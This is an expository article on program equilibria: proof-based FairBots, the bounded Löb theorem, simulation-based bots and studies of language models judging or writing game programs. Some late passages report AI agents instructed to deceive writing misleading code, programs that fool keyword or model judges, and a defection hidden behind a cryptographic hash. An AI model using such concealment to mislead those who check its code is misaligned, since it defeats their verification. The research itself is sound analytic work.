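*Suppose the proof system proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, there is a threshold such that the system proves p(k) for every k above it.*

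How fast *f* must grow depends on two lengths that don't matter when proofs can be arbitrarily long. The first is the length of the number *k*, which takes about log *k* characters to write down. The second is the length of a proof that another proof exists. If *φ* has a proof of *n* characters, then *E*(*n*) characters are enough to prove that it does. Critch expects *E*(*n*) to be roughly proportional to *n* in practical proof systems, in which case *f*(*k*) only has to grow faster than log *k*.

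The proof follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem but also tracks the lengths of proofs. It uses a function *g* that grows faster than log *k* but slowly enough that *E*(*g*(*k*)) stays well below *f*(*k*) for large *k*. The diagonal lemma gives a claim *ψ*(*k*) that is provably equivalent to "if *ψ*(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*)".

1. Suppose *ψ*(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters. A proof of at most *E*(*g*(*k*)) characters then shows that this short proof exists. Together, the two proofs yield a proof of *p*(*k*), which has fewer than *f*(*k*) characters if *k* is large.
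2. By assumption, *p*(*k*) is true if it has a proof that short. So for all large *k*, if *ψ*(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. But that is what *ψ*(*k*) says, so the system has now proved *ψ*(*k*) for all large *k*.
3. Step 2 gives a single proof of fixed length. Applying it to a particular *k* adds only about log *k* characters and a constant. For large *k*, *ψ*(*k*) therefore has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters.
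4. By steps 2 and 3, *p*(*k*) is true for all large *k*.

Let *p*(*k*) be the claim that two copies of FairBot(*k*) cooperate with each other, and let *f*(*k*) = *k*. If *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, both copies find it and cooperate, so the theorem's assumption holds. They therefore cooperate for every *k* above some threshold.

The theorem doesn't give the threshold's value. If a designer chooses too small a *k*, two copies defect and each designer gets 1. A larger *k* is always safe because FairBot(*k*) remains unexploitable, but the search may take longer.

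The number of texts to check grows exponentially with *k*, so the search can take very long. The length of the proof of cooperation grows only with the number of digits in *k*, so a short proof can establish the result of a match that would be impractical to run. This is consistent with the budget theorem, because FairBot(*k*) doesn't certify every cooperator.

Critch and colleagues point out that the argument doesn't depend on the order in which the programs search for proofs. If both programs checked the right proof first, they would cooperate within a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that existing proof software could make two such programs cooperate on an ordinary computer, but leave this as an open problem.

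The same method works for CIMCIC(*k*), which cooperates if it can prove within *k* characters that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. A proof of mutual cooperation that uses at most half the limit leaves room for the few extra lines needed to derive this implication. Critch and colleagues use this to show that, for large *k*, CIMCIC(*k*) cooperates with its own copy and with FairBot(*k*).

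### Different programs with different limits

Two designers working independently would probably write different programs with different limits. Critch's paper covers this case with a condition called *G*-fairness, where *G* is an increasing function. A program with limit *k* is *G*-fair if the proof system can prove that the program cooperates whenever there is a proof, at most *k* + *G*(*ℓ*) characters long, that its opponent cooperates. Here *ℓ* is the length of the opponent's text. The condition adds *G*(*ℓ*) because proofs about longer programs tend to be longer.

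The theorem is that *if G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other once both of their limits are above some threshold*. The exact condition is *G*(*ℓ*) > 6*f*(2^*ℓ*), for a function *f* that meets the requirement in the bounded Löb theorem and grows more slowly than *k*. If *E*(*n*) is proportional to *n*, we can take *f*(*k*) = (log₂ *k*)², and an allowance of 7*ℓ*² is enough. For an opponent with 1,000 characters, this adds seven million characters to the limit.

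To prove the theorem, let *A* and *B* be two families of *G*-fair programs, each with one program for every limit. Let *p*(*k*) be the claim that *A* with limit *m* and *B* with limit *n* cooperate for all *m* and *n* greater than *k*. Suppose *p*(*k*) has a short proof. Inserting particular values of *m* and *n* turns it into a proof that those two programs cooperate, and adds a number of characters that depends on the number of digits in *m* and *n*. Each program's text contains its own limit, so the allowance for program length covers the extra characters. Each program therefore has a proof within its limit that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. This shows that *p*(*k*) is true if it has a short proof, so by the bounded Löb theorem, *p*(*k*) is true for all large *k*.

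This extends the earlier result about differently written FairBots to programs that always halt. The programs can use different languages and search methods, but they must share a suitable proof system that can prove each of them is *G*-fair.

### A failed search may be hard to prove

Critch and colleagues leave the proof system unspecified and assume that it is efficient enough. Duclaux and colleagues use a particular system, *S*, which is Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each move, and an extra axiom. Under this axiom, one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, but which is which is left open. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

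For this system, Duclaux and colleagues prove a bound on *E*(*n*) instead of assuming one. Their bound is a polynomial of degree 16, which grows much faster than a proportional bound. It is still sufficient because the Löb argument applies it only to proofs of length at most a power of log *k*, so the result remains far below *k* when *k* is large.

A successful search shows that a short proof exists, but showing that a search fails may take a much longer proof. *S* can always prove that a particular search fails by checking every text within the limit, but that proof may be far too long for a program with the same limit to find.

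When a program's search for a proof fails, there may be no proof within the same length limit that the search fails and that the program makes the resulting move. Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program called AntiBot(*k*), which searches for a proof of at most *k* symbols that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system is sound, the search must fail, because finding a proof would make AntiBot(*k*) cooperate and so make the proved statement false. AntiBot(*k*) therefore defects, but no proof of at most *k* symbols shows that it does.

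### A match that depends on an open problem

This difficulty leaves the result of some simple matches unknown. CupodTrollBot(*k*) defects if it finds a proof of at most *k* symbols that its opponent's text is identical to that of CupodBot(*k*), and it cooperates otherwise. Against FairBot(*k*), that claim is false, so CupodTrollBot(*k*) finds no proof and cooperates. But FairBot(*k*) cooperates only if it can prove within *k* symbols that CupodTrollBot(*k*) cooperates, which requires proving that CupodTrollBot(*k*)'s search fails.

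A proof that an unlimited search fails would also show that the proof system is consistent. Similarly, a proof that CupodTrollBot's search fails would show that *S* has no proof of a contradiction with up to about *k* symbols.

For each number *n*, let Con(*n*) be the claim that no proof in *S* of at most *n* symbols ends in a contradiction. *S* proves each of these claims, since each requires only a finite check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that any proof of Con(*n*) in *S* must have at least *n* to the power *ε* symbols, for some positive constant *ε*. According to Duclaux and colleagues, who call this the bounded consistency problem, it is an open question whether a proof of about *n* symbols always exists.

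If FairBot(*k*) finds the proof it needs, both programs cooperate and each designer gets 2. If no proof is short enough, FairBot(*k*) defects and its designer gets 3, while CupodTrollBot's designer gets 0. Showing that FairBot(*k*) finds the proof for all large *k* would settle the bounded consistency problem.

CupodTrollBot could avoid the problem by comparing the two texts directly. For large *k*, the comparison would be short enough for FairBot(*k*) to verify, and both programs would cooperate. CupodTrollBot would cooperate with FairBot(*k*) in either version, but this is easy to prove only in the version that compares texts.

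PrudentBot has a similar problem when its proofs have a length limit. The unlimited PrudentBot uses a stronger proof system to check that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but Duclaux and colleagues study a version with one proof system and one length limit. If proofs that a search has failed are short enough, this version reaches mutual cooperation with its own copy and with FairBot(*k*). Otherwise, both programs defect in each pairing.

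### FairBot against its mirror image

CupodBot(*k*) never exploits its opponent, because it defects only after proving that the opponent defects. Two copies of it defect against each other when *k* is large, even though this rule may make it seem more cooperative than FairBot(*k*). Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot(*k*) defects and CupodBot(*k*) cooperates when they play each other, but could not prove it.

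The two programs are mirror images, which suggests but does not prove that they make opposite moves. If they do, FairBot(*k*) must be the one that defects, because it is unexploitable. However, the proof system might not treat the two moves alike. For example, if it represents C as 0 and D as 1, a claim about cooperation might have a proof of *k* symbols while the matching claim about defection needs *k* + 1.

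Duclaux and colleagues designed *S* to prevent this. Its axioms stay the same when the symbols for C and D are exchanged, so exchanging them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Claims about programs need extra care because they refer to each program by a code number, and an ordinary code number would not change when the symbols are exchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to a program and its mirror image by the same number, combined with the two symbols in a different order.

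With this arrangement, replacing each program in a match with its mirror image reverses both moves. Suppose FairBot(*k*) plays *a* against CupodBot(*k*), which plays *b*. After the replacement, CupodBot(*k*) plays the opposite of *a* and FairBot(*k*) plays the opposite of *b*. This is the same match with the players in the other order, so *b* must be the opposite of *a*. Since FairBot(*k*) never cooperates with a defector, it defects and CupodBot(*k*) cooperates. With the payoffs used so far, FairBot's designer gets 3 and CupodBot's designer gets 0.

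This proves the conjecture for *S* and every *k*. When *k* is very small, both searches fail and both programs make their default moves, so the result is the same. For larger *k*, FairBot(*k*) still defects, but CupodBot(*k*) cannot prove this within *k* symbols.

### Checking the results by computer

Duclaux and colleagues formalised their results in Lean 4, in about 159,000 lines of code. Language models wrote most of the code, and Lean checked every proof. To trust the results, a reader has to check that ten central definitions express what they should, but doesn't have to read the proofs. About 96,000 of the lines prove the bound on the length of a proof that another proof exists.

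The formalisation covers all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program against its own copy. It settles 69 of them, and for the other nine it proves how the result depends on whether certain short proofs exist.

Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in an example by Critch and colleagues, who had stated that the program DIMCID(*k*) cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID(*k*) defects if it can prove within *k* characters that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. If there is a short proof that DIMCID(*k*) defects, this implication follows in a few more steps because its "if" part is false, so DIMCID(*k*) finds a proof of it and defects. By the bounded Löb theorem, DIMCID(*k*) therefore defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot, when *k* is large enough.

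### Equilibria among eight programs

To see which programs designers would choose, Duclaux and colleagues studied a game with eight available programs. Three of these are CooperateBot, DefectBot and CupodBot(*k*), and another is FairBot(*k*), which they call DupocBot. The other four run their opponent against simpler programs:

| Program | Cooperates if and only if |
|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
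| DBot | the opponent defects against DefectBot |
| OBot | the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | the opponent defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent's move |

Their payoffs differ slightly from those used so far. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1.

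Designers may choose their programs at random. The game has infinitely many equilibria, but all of them are combinations of 21 extreme equilibria, which are the corner points of the set. The equilibria form three separate groups:

| Extreme equilibria | Programs used | Probability of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | FairBot(*k*), alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 1 | 2 |
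| 1 | CooperateBot, OBot and EBot | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| 4 | DefectBot, alone or with OBot | 0 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each designer chooses FairBot(*k*) with probability at least 1/9. Suppose a designer chooses CooperateBot with probability *c*, TitForTatBot with probability *t* and FairBot(*k*) with probability *d*. DefectBot gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against the other two, so it would be a profitable deviation unless 3*c* ≤ 2. OBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and 0 against FairBot(*k*), so an equilibrium also requires 2*c* + 3*t* ≤ 2. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, the first condition gives *t* + *d* ≥ 1/3 and the second gives *t* ≤ 2*d*, so *d* must be at least 1/9. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 used earlier, the same calculation for mixtures of these three programs gives a minimum of 1/4.

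Duclaux and colleagues then used replicator dynamics to simulate 1,000 populations that began with random shares of the eight programs. All of them reached full cooperation. FairBot(*k*) survived in every population, with a final share of at least 15%. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot also survived in 955 populations.

The outcomes of two matches behind these figures, FairBot(*k*) against DBot and against EBot, depend on the bounded consistency problem. DBot, for example, cooperates with FairBot(*k*) because FairBot(*k*) fails to find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. The figures assume that FairBot(*k*) cannot prove this failure within its limit. Under the assumption that it can, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended.

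The outcome also depends on which programs are available. Duclaux and colleagues added CupodTrollBot and a similar program that defects only against FairBot(*k*). The second program cooperates even with DefectBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage over FairBot(*k*). In this larger game, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation.

If designers could submit any program, most of the cooperative mixtures would no longer be equilibria. A designer could submit a program that defects against the exact text of TitForTatBot and cooperates with everything else. TitForTatBot cooperates with this program because the program cooperates with CooperateBot. For large *k*, FairBot(*k*) also cooperates, because it can prove that the program cooperates with it. The program therefore gets 3 against TitForTatBot and 2 against CooperateBot and FairBot(*k*). In a mixture of only CooperateBot and FairBot(*k*),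 a program that defects against the exact text of CooperateBot does better in the same way. Of these cooperative equilibria, only the one in which both designers always submit FairBot(*k*) remains.

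## Simulation and fallible judgement in place of certification

A player who can tolerate some mistakes doesn't need a certifier. The simplest way to predict an opponent's move is to run its program, but two programs that both do this run each other forever.

The *ε*-grounded FairBot from Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* avoids this endless chain by cooperating with probability *ε* without running its opponent. Otherwise, it runs its opponent and copies the move. When two copies play each other, each run in the chain has probability *ε* of being the last, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last run outputs C and every earlier run copies that move, so both players cooperate. Each player's chain has 1/*ε* runs on average. If *ε* is 0.1, the average is ten runs, and about one chain in 200 has more than 50.

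Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. The last run in the chain corresponds to the first round.

### Why defecting does not pay

Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability *x* when its input is the text of the *ε*-grounded FairBot. The *ε*-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability *ε* + (1 − *ε*)*x*. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player gets one point for defecting and two points if the other player cooperates. The opponent's designer therefore gets on average

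1 − *x* + 2(*ε* + (1 − *ε*)*x*) = 1 + 2*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)*x*.

Constant defection earns 1 + 2*ε* and constant cooperation earns 2. If *ε* is at most 1/2, no value of *x* earns more than 2, so two copies form an equilibrium. The opponent can't gain by cooperating only in simulations, because its input is the same in a simulation as in the real match.

If *ε* is 0.1, the *ε*-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot one time in ten, so on average DefectBot's designer gets 1.2 and the other designer gets 0.9. This makes the program exploitable. Among programs that don't randomise, only unexploitable ones can sustain mutual cooperation in equilibrium, but this one can do so as long as a designer who exploits it gets no more than 2 on average. A smaller *ε* reduces the loss but makes the simulation take longer. If *ε* is 0.01, DefectBot's designer gets only 1.02, but a chain between two copies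 has 100 runs on average.

A contrarian that runs its opponent and does the opposite no longer causes a contradiction. Let *c* be the probability that the *ε*-grounded FairBot cooperates with it. The contrarian cooperates with probability 1 − *c*, so *c* = *ε* + (1 − *ε*)(1 − *c*), which gives *c* = 1/(2 − *ε*). If *ε* is 0.1, *c* is about 0.53 and the contrarian's designer gets about 1.58 on average, less than cooperation would earn.

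### What simulation still assumes

With probability 1 − *ε*, the *ε*-grounded FairBot runs its opponent, and if that opponent never halts, FairBot never outputs a move. If running forever counts as defection, the opponent's designer gets 1 + 2*ε*, the same as with DefectBot, and the equilibrium still holds. A real player would need a deadline, and any deadline would cut off some slow programs that would eventually have cooperated.

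Two programs that simulate each other can both finish even if only one of them sometimes cooperates without simulating. According to Oesterheld, a program that always copies its simulated opponent cooperates with an *ε*-grounded FairBot, because the chain of simulations ends when a run of FairBot cooperates without simulating.

Since the *ε*-grounded FairBot uses its opponent's text only to run it, it responds in the same way to any two programs that behave alike. This also explains why it cooperates with the proof-based FairBot. If Peano arithmetic proves that the *ε*-grounded program cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates. The *ε*-grounded program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it cooperates too. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the *ε*-grounded program cooperates.

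Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, that this kind of robustness is still an informal idea. Papers argue that one program is more robust than another, but they usually don't define robustness as precisely as they define Nash equilibrium.

### More than two players

The method breaks down with three players if each program has to run the other two. Each run ends at once with probability *ε* and otherwise starts two more. If *ε* is 0.1, the number of runs grows without end in eight cases out of nine.

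Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by having each program randomly choose the length of its simulation before it starts. The program receives an endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first number below *ε*. If the count is zero, it makes an opening move. Otherwise it runs every player's program on sequences with one or more numbers removed from the front. Simulated programs of the same kind then have smaller counts, so the process ends. The program treats the simulated moves as the history of a repeated game and can respond to all of them, not only the last.

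Many of these simulations are duplicates. Without a way to reuse results, the average running time is infinite for small *ε*, even though the process ends with probability 1. If the programs store their results, the average time is polynomial in 1/*ε*.

### Shared and private randomness

If all the programs receive the same random sequence, simulation can sustain any average payoffs the players could get by randomising together, as long as each player gets more than their minmax payoff. These payoffs include the coin-toss result in the Battle of the Sexes, which Tennenholtz's theorem does not cover.

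In this version, programs also have private random numbers, which a player could use to hide a deviation. Cooper and colleagues point out that, by Rice's theorem, it is undecidable whether a program's move depends on its private numbers. Their simulations instead check whether the program reads those numbers during the run. If it does, the simulation hides the program's move, and the other programs can punish that program.

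With only private randomness, simulations are less informative, because the simulated move and the real one may come from different random draws. Cooper and colleagues give a game in which player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending it doubles it to $6. Player 2 can be greedy and keep all $6, or be fair, return $4 and keep $2.

Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's once and sends the money if the simulated move is fair. If player 2's program is greedy with probability *g*, player 2 gets (1 − *g*)(2 + 4*g*) on average. This is $2.25 if *g* is 1/4, which is more than the $2 player 2 gets by always being fair. Now suppose player 1's program runs player 2's twice, with separate random draws, and sends the money only if both moves are fair. Player 2 then gets (1 − *g*)²(2 + 4*g*) on average. That is never more than $2, so always being fair is a best reply.

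Extra samples don't solve the problem in every game. In another example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. Pirate 1 or pirate 2 can get 14 by defecting, unless both of the other pirates hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Cooper and colleagues prove that with private randomness, programs can't sustain full cooperation in equilibrium if they use their opponents' texts only to run them. The proof assumes that programs don't punish each other by running forever.

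The proof uses the random depth of each program's simulations, meaning the length of the longest chain of programs running one another. A pirate can defect only when its own simulations reach some depth *t*, and another pirate's program can detect this only if its simulations reach depth *t* + 1. Let *t* be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4.

- Pirate 1 gains 4 from an undetected defection and loses only 1 if both others hire lawyers. To deter pirate 1, pirate 2's program must reach depth *t* + 1 with probability at least 3/4.
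- Pirate 2 could then defect at depth *t* + 1. To deter that, pirate 1's program must reach depth *t* + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of *t*.

Defecting in return doesn't work as punishment either. A pirate who defects at least 3/4 of the time still gets 14 for each defection, so averages at least 10.5.

Programs that compare texts can sustain full cooperation among the pirates, because no pirate's minmax payoff is above 9. Simulation with private randomness therefore reaches fewer payoffs than Tennenholtz's theorem allows. The gap hardly matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, because each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff. Cooper and colleagues show that in such games, simulation with private randomness reaches every payoff in Tennenholtz's theorem that gives each player more than their minmax payoff.

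### Is simulation or proof cheaper?

Oesterheld argues that simulation takes less computation than searching for a proof. Two *ε*-grounded FairBots with *ε* = 0.1 need about ten runs each, whereas a search for a 100-character proof has more than 10¹⁹⁷ candidate texts to check.

Critch and colleagues reply that proof can take less computation than mutual simulation if programs first try hypotheses that would cut short their reasoning about each other, as two copies of FairBot(*k*) could. But which proof to try first depends on how the opponent's program works, so with a stranger's program, how much computation this saves depends on how well the search is guided. Cooper and colleagues add that if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its move may be impossible in practice, while a simulation only has to run the network.

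Simulation can be slow too, and *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long run times as a weakness of the *ε*-grounded FairBot. When this bot meets FairBot(*k*), it usually has to run FairBot(*k*)'s entire proof search, although a short proof may already show what the result will be.

Duclaux and colleagues see simulation and proof as closely related, because a completed run is itself a proof of the program's move. On that view, simulation builds one particular proof, whose length depends on how long the opponent runs, while a proof search may find a shorter one. Simulation therefore works better against a fast program that is hard to read, and proof search works better against a slow program that is clearly written. A program that simulates its opponent must also occasionally cooperate with defectors in order to finish, which a program that searches for proofs avoids.

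### How many mistakes a judge can make

A program could also judge its opponent by reading the opponent's text, without running it or proving anything about it. Simple versions of this method are easy to fool. Oesterheld told Filan about a tournament around 2014 in which many programs searched their opponents' texts for particular words. As Oesterheld remembered it, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

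A language model can use much more than keywords, but its judgements are neither sound nor complete. Suppose a program cooperates exactly when a model judges its opponent to be cooperative. Let *m* be the probability that the model rejects a copy of this program, and *e* the probability that it accepts a program that always defects. Two copies get 2 − *m* each on average, and a defector playing against one gets 1 + 2*e*. Defecting gives no advantage as long as 2*e* + *m* is at most 1.

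This leaves room for many mistakes. If *e* and *m* are both 12%, 2*e* + *m* is only 0.36. But *e* must be the error rate for the most misleading defector a designer can write, which may be far above the average. If some defector always fools the model, its designer gets 3.

### Predicting cooperation from code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran the strategies to find the correct answers and measured the models' average accuracy. To see whether the models relied on descriptive names, they also tested versions of the code with uninformative class names and versions with every name scrambled.

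| Model | Original names | Class names replaced | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Scrambling the names made little difference to the best models' accuracy, so they must have followed much of the programs' logic. All the models were less accurate on strategies that randomise.

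The test was easier than certification in a program game, because running a strategy for ten rounds always gives the answer, the strategies don't read their opponents' code, and nobody wrote them to mislead a model. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also note that the models may have seen writing about these strategies in training. Even the best score in the table corresponds to about 29 wrong answers, and a false certificate lowers accuracy by the same amount as a missed cooperator.

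Newer models would probably score higher. But the limit on randomised classifiers described earlier also applies to language models, so no model that always answers can be reliable on every program.

In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other, saw the opponent's latest code and then revised their own. Each contest had ten such stages. The programs examined the opponent's code much more in the first stage than afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variants of tit for tat. These respond to past moves, which a one-round program game doesn't have. Agents instructed to deceive sometimes wrote code that seemed intended to mislead, but they didn't do much better than their opponents.

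### Writing a reply to a known program

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites Rice's theorem as a reason to use language models as "approximate interpreters" of code. Their method gives o4-mini the opponent's program and has it write a best reply. It then runs the two programs together and returns any errors and the resulting payoffs to the model, which revises its reply.

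The method quickly found the best joint result in three small games in which both players always get the same payoff, but it was unstable in a more complex game in which two agents move around a grid and collect food together. The players' interests never conflict in these games, so neither player could gain by writing misleading code. The model reads the opponent's code while writing a program, but the finished program doesn't read it, so it can't change its move if the opponent submits different code. The program therefore can't punish a deviation, which a cooperative equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires.

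### Finding a difference between two programs

In *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025) train models to detect when similar programs behave differently. One model receives a program *P* and writes a variant *Q* and an input on which the two differ. A second model receives only *P* and *Q* and has to find such an input. Each answer can be checked by running both programs on the input. After one round of training, the second model's success rate on programs new to both models rose from 88.4% to 91.7%. The benefit did not carry over reliably to other tasks. On a test with swapped function names, accuracy rose from 1.65% to 5.35% for one model but did not improve for another.

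Deciding whether two arbitrary programs behave alike is undecidable, but here the second model can rely on the fact that they differ. Miceli Barone and colleagues prove that no program can always find the difference even so. For any program *A* that needs no input, let *P* and *Q* work as follows:

| Input | *P* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | runs *A*, then outputs 1 | outputs 1 |
| 1 | runs forever | runs *A*, then outputs 1 |
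| 2 or more | runs forever | runs forever |

*P* and *Q* differ only on input 1 if *A* halts, and only on input 0 if *A* never halts. A program that always found the difference would therefore decide whether *A* halts.

Miceli Barone and colleagues also describe inequivalence as semi-decidable. This is true if both programs halt on an input where they differ, because a search will eventually find that input, but it is false in general, since their own proof uses programs that differ only where one of them runs forever.

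In the experiments, every run stops after a few seconds, which makes each question decidable. Miceli Barone and colleagues argue that the second model still can't always be right if it has to answer within the same time limit as the programs it judges. As with the budget theorem, this means a model with more time can keep producing harder problems.

A player can prove that an opponent is not equivalent to a known cooperator by finding a difference between them, but finding none does not prove that they are equivalent, so the player has no certificate. Miceli Barone and colleagues show that a difference is easy to hide with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into a short code that is practically impossible to reverse. Their example program behaves normally except on inputs with a particular hash.

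In a program game, a designer could submit a program that defects only against opponents whose text has a particular hash. Its code doesn't reveal which opponent that is, so a model that only reads the code has little chance of finding out. A player who runs the program on their own program's text learns almost at once whether it defects against them.
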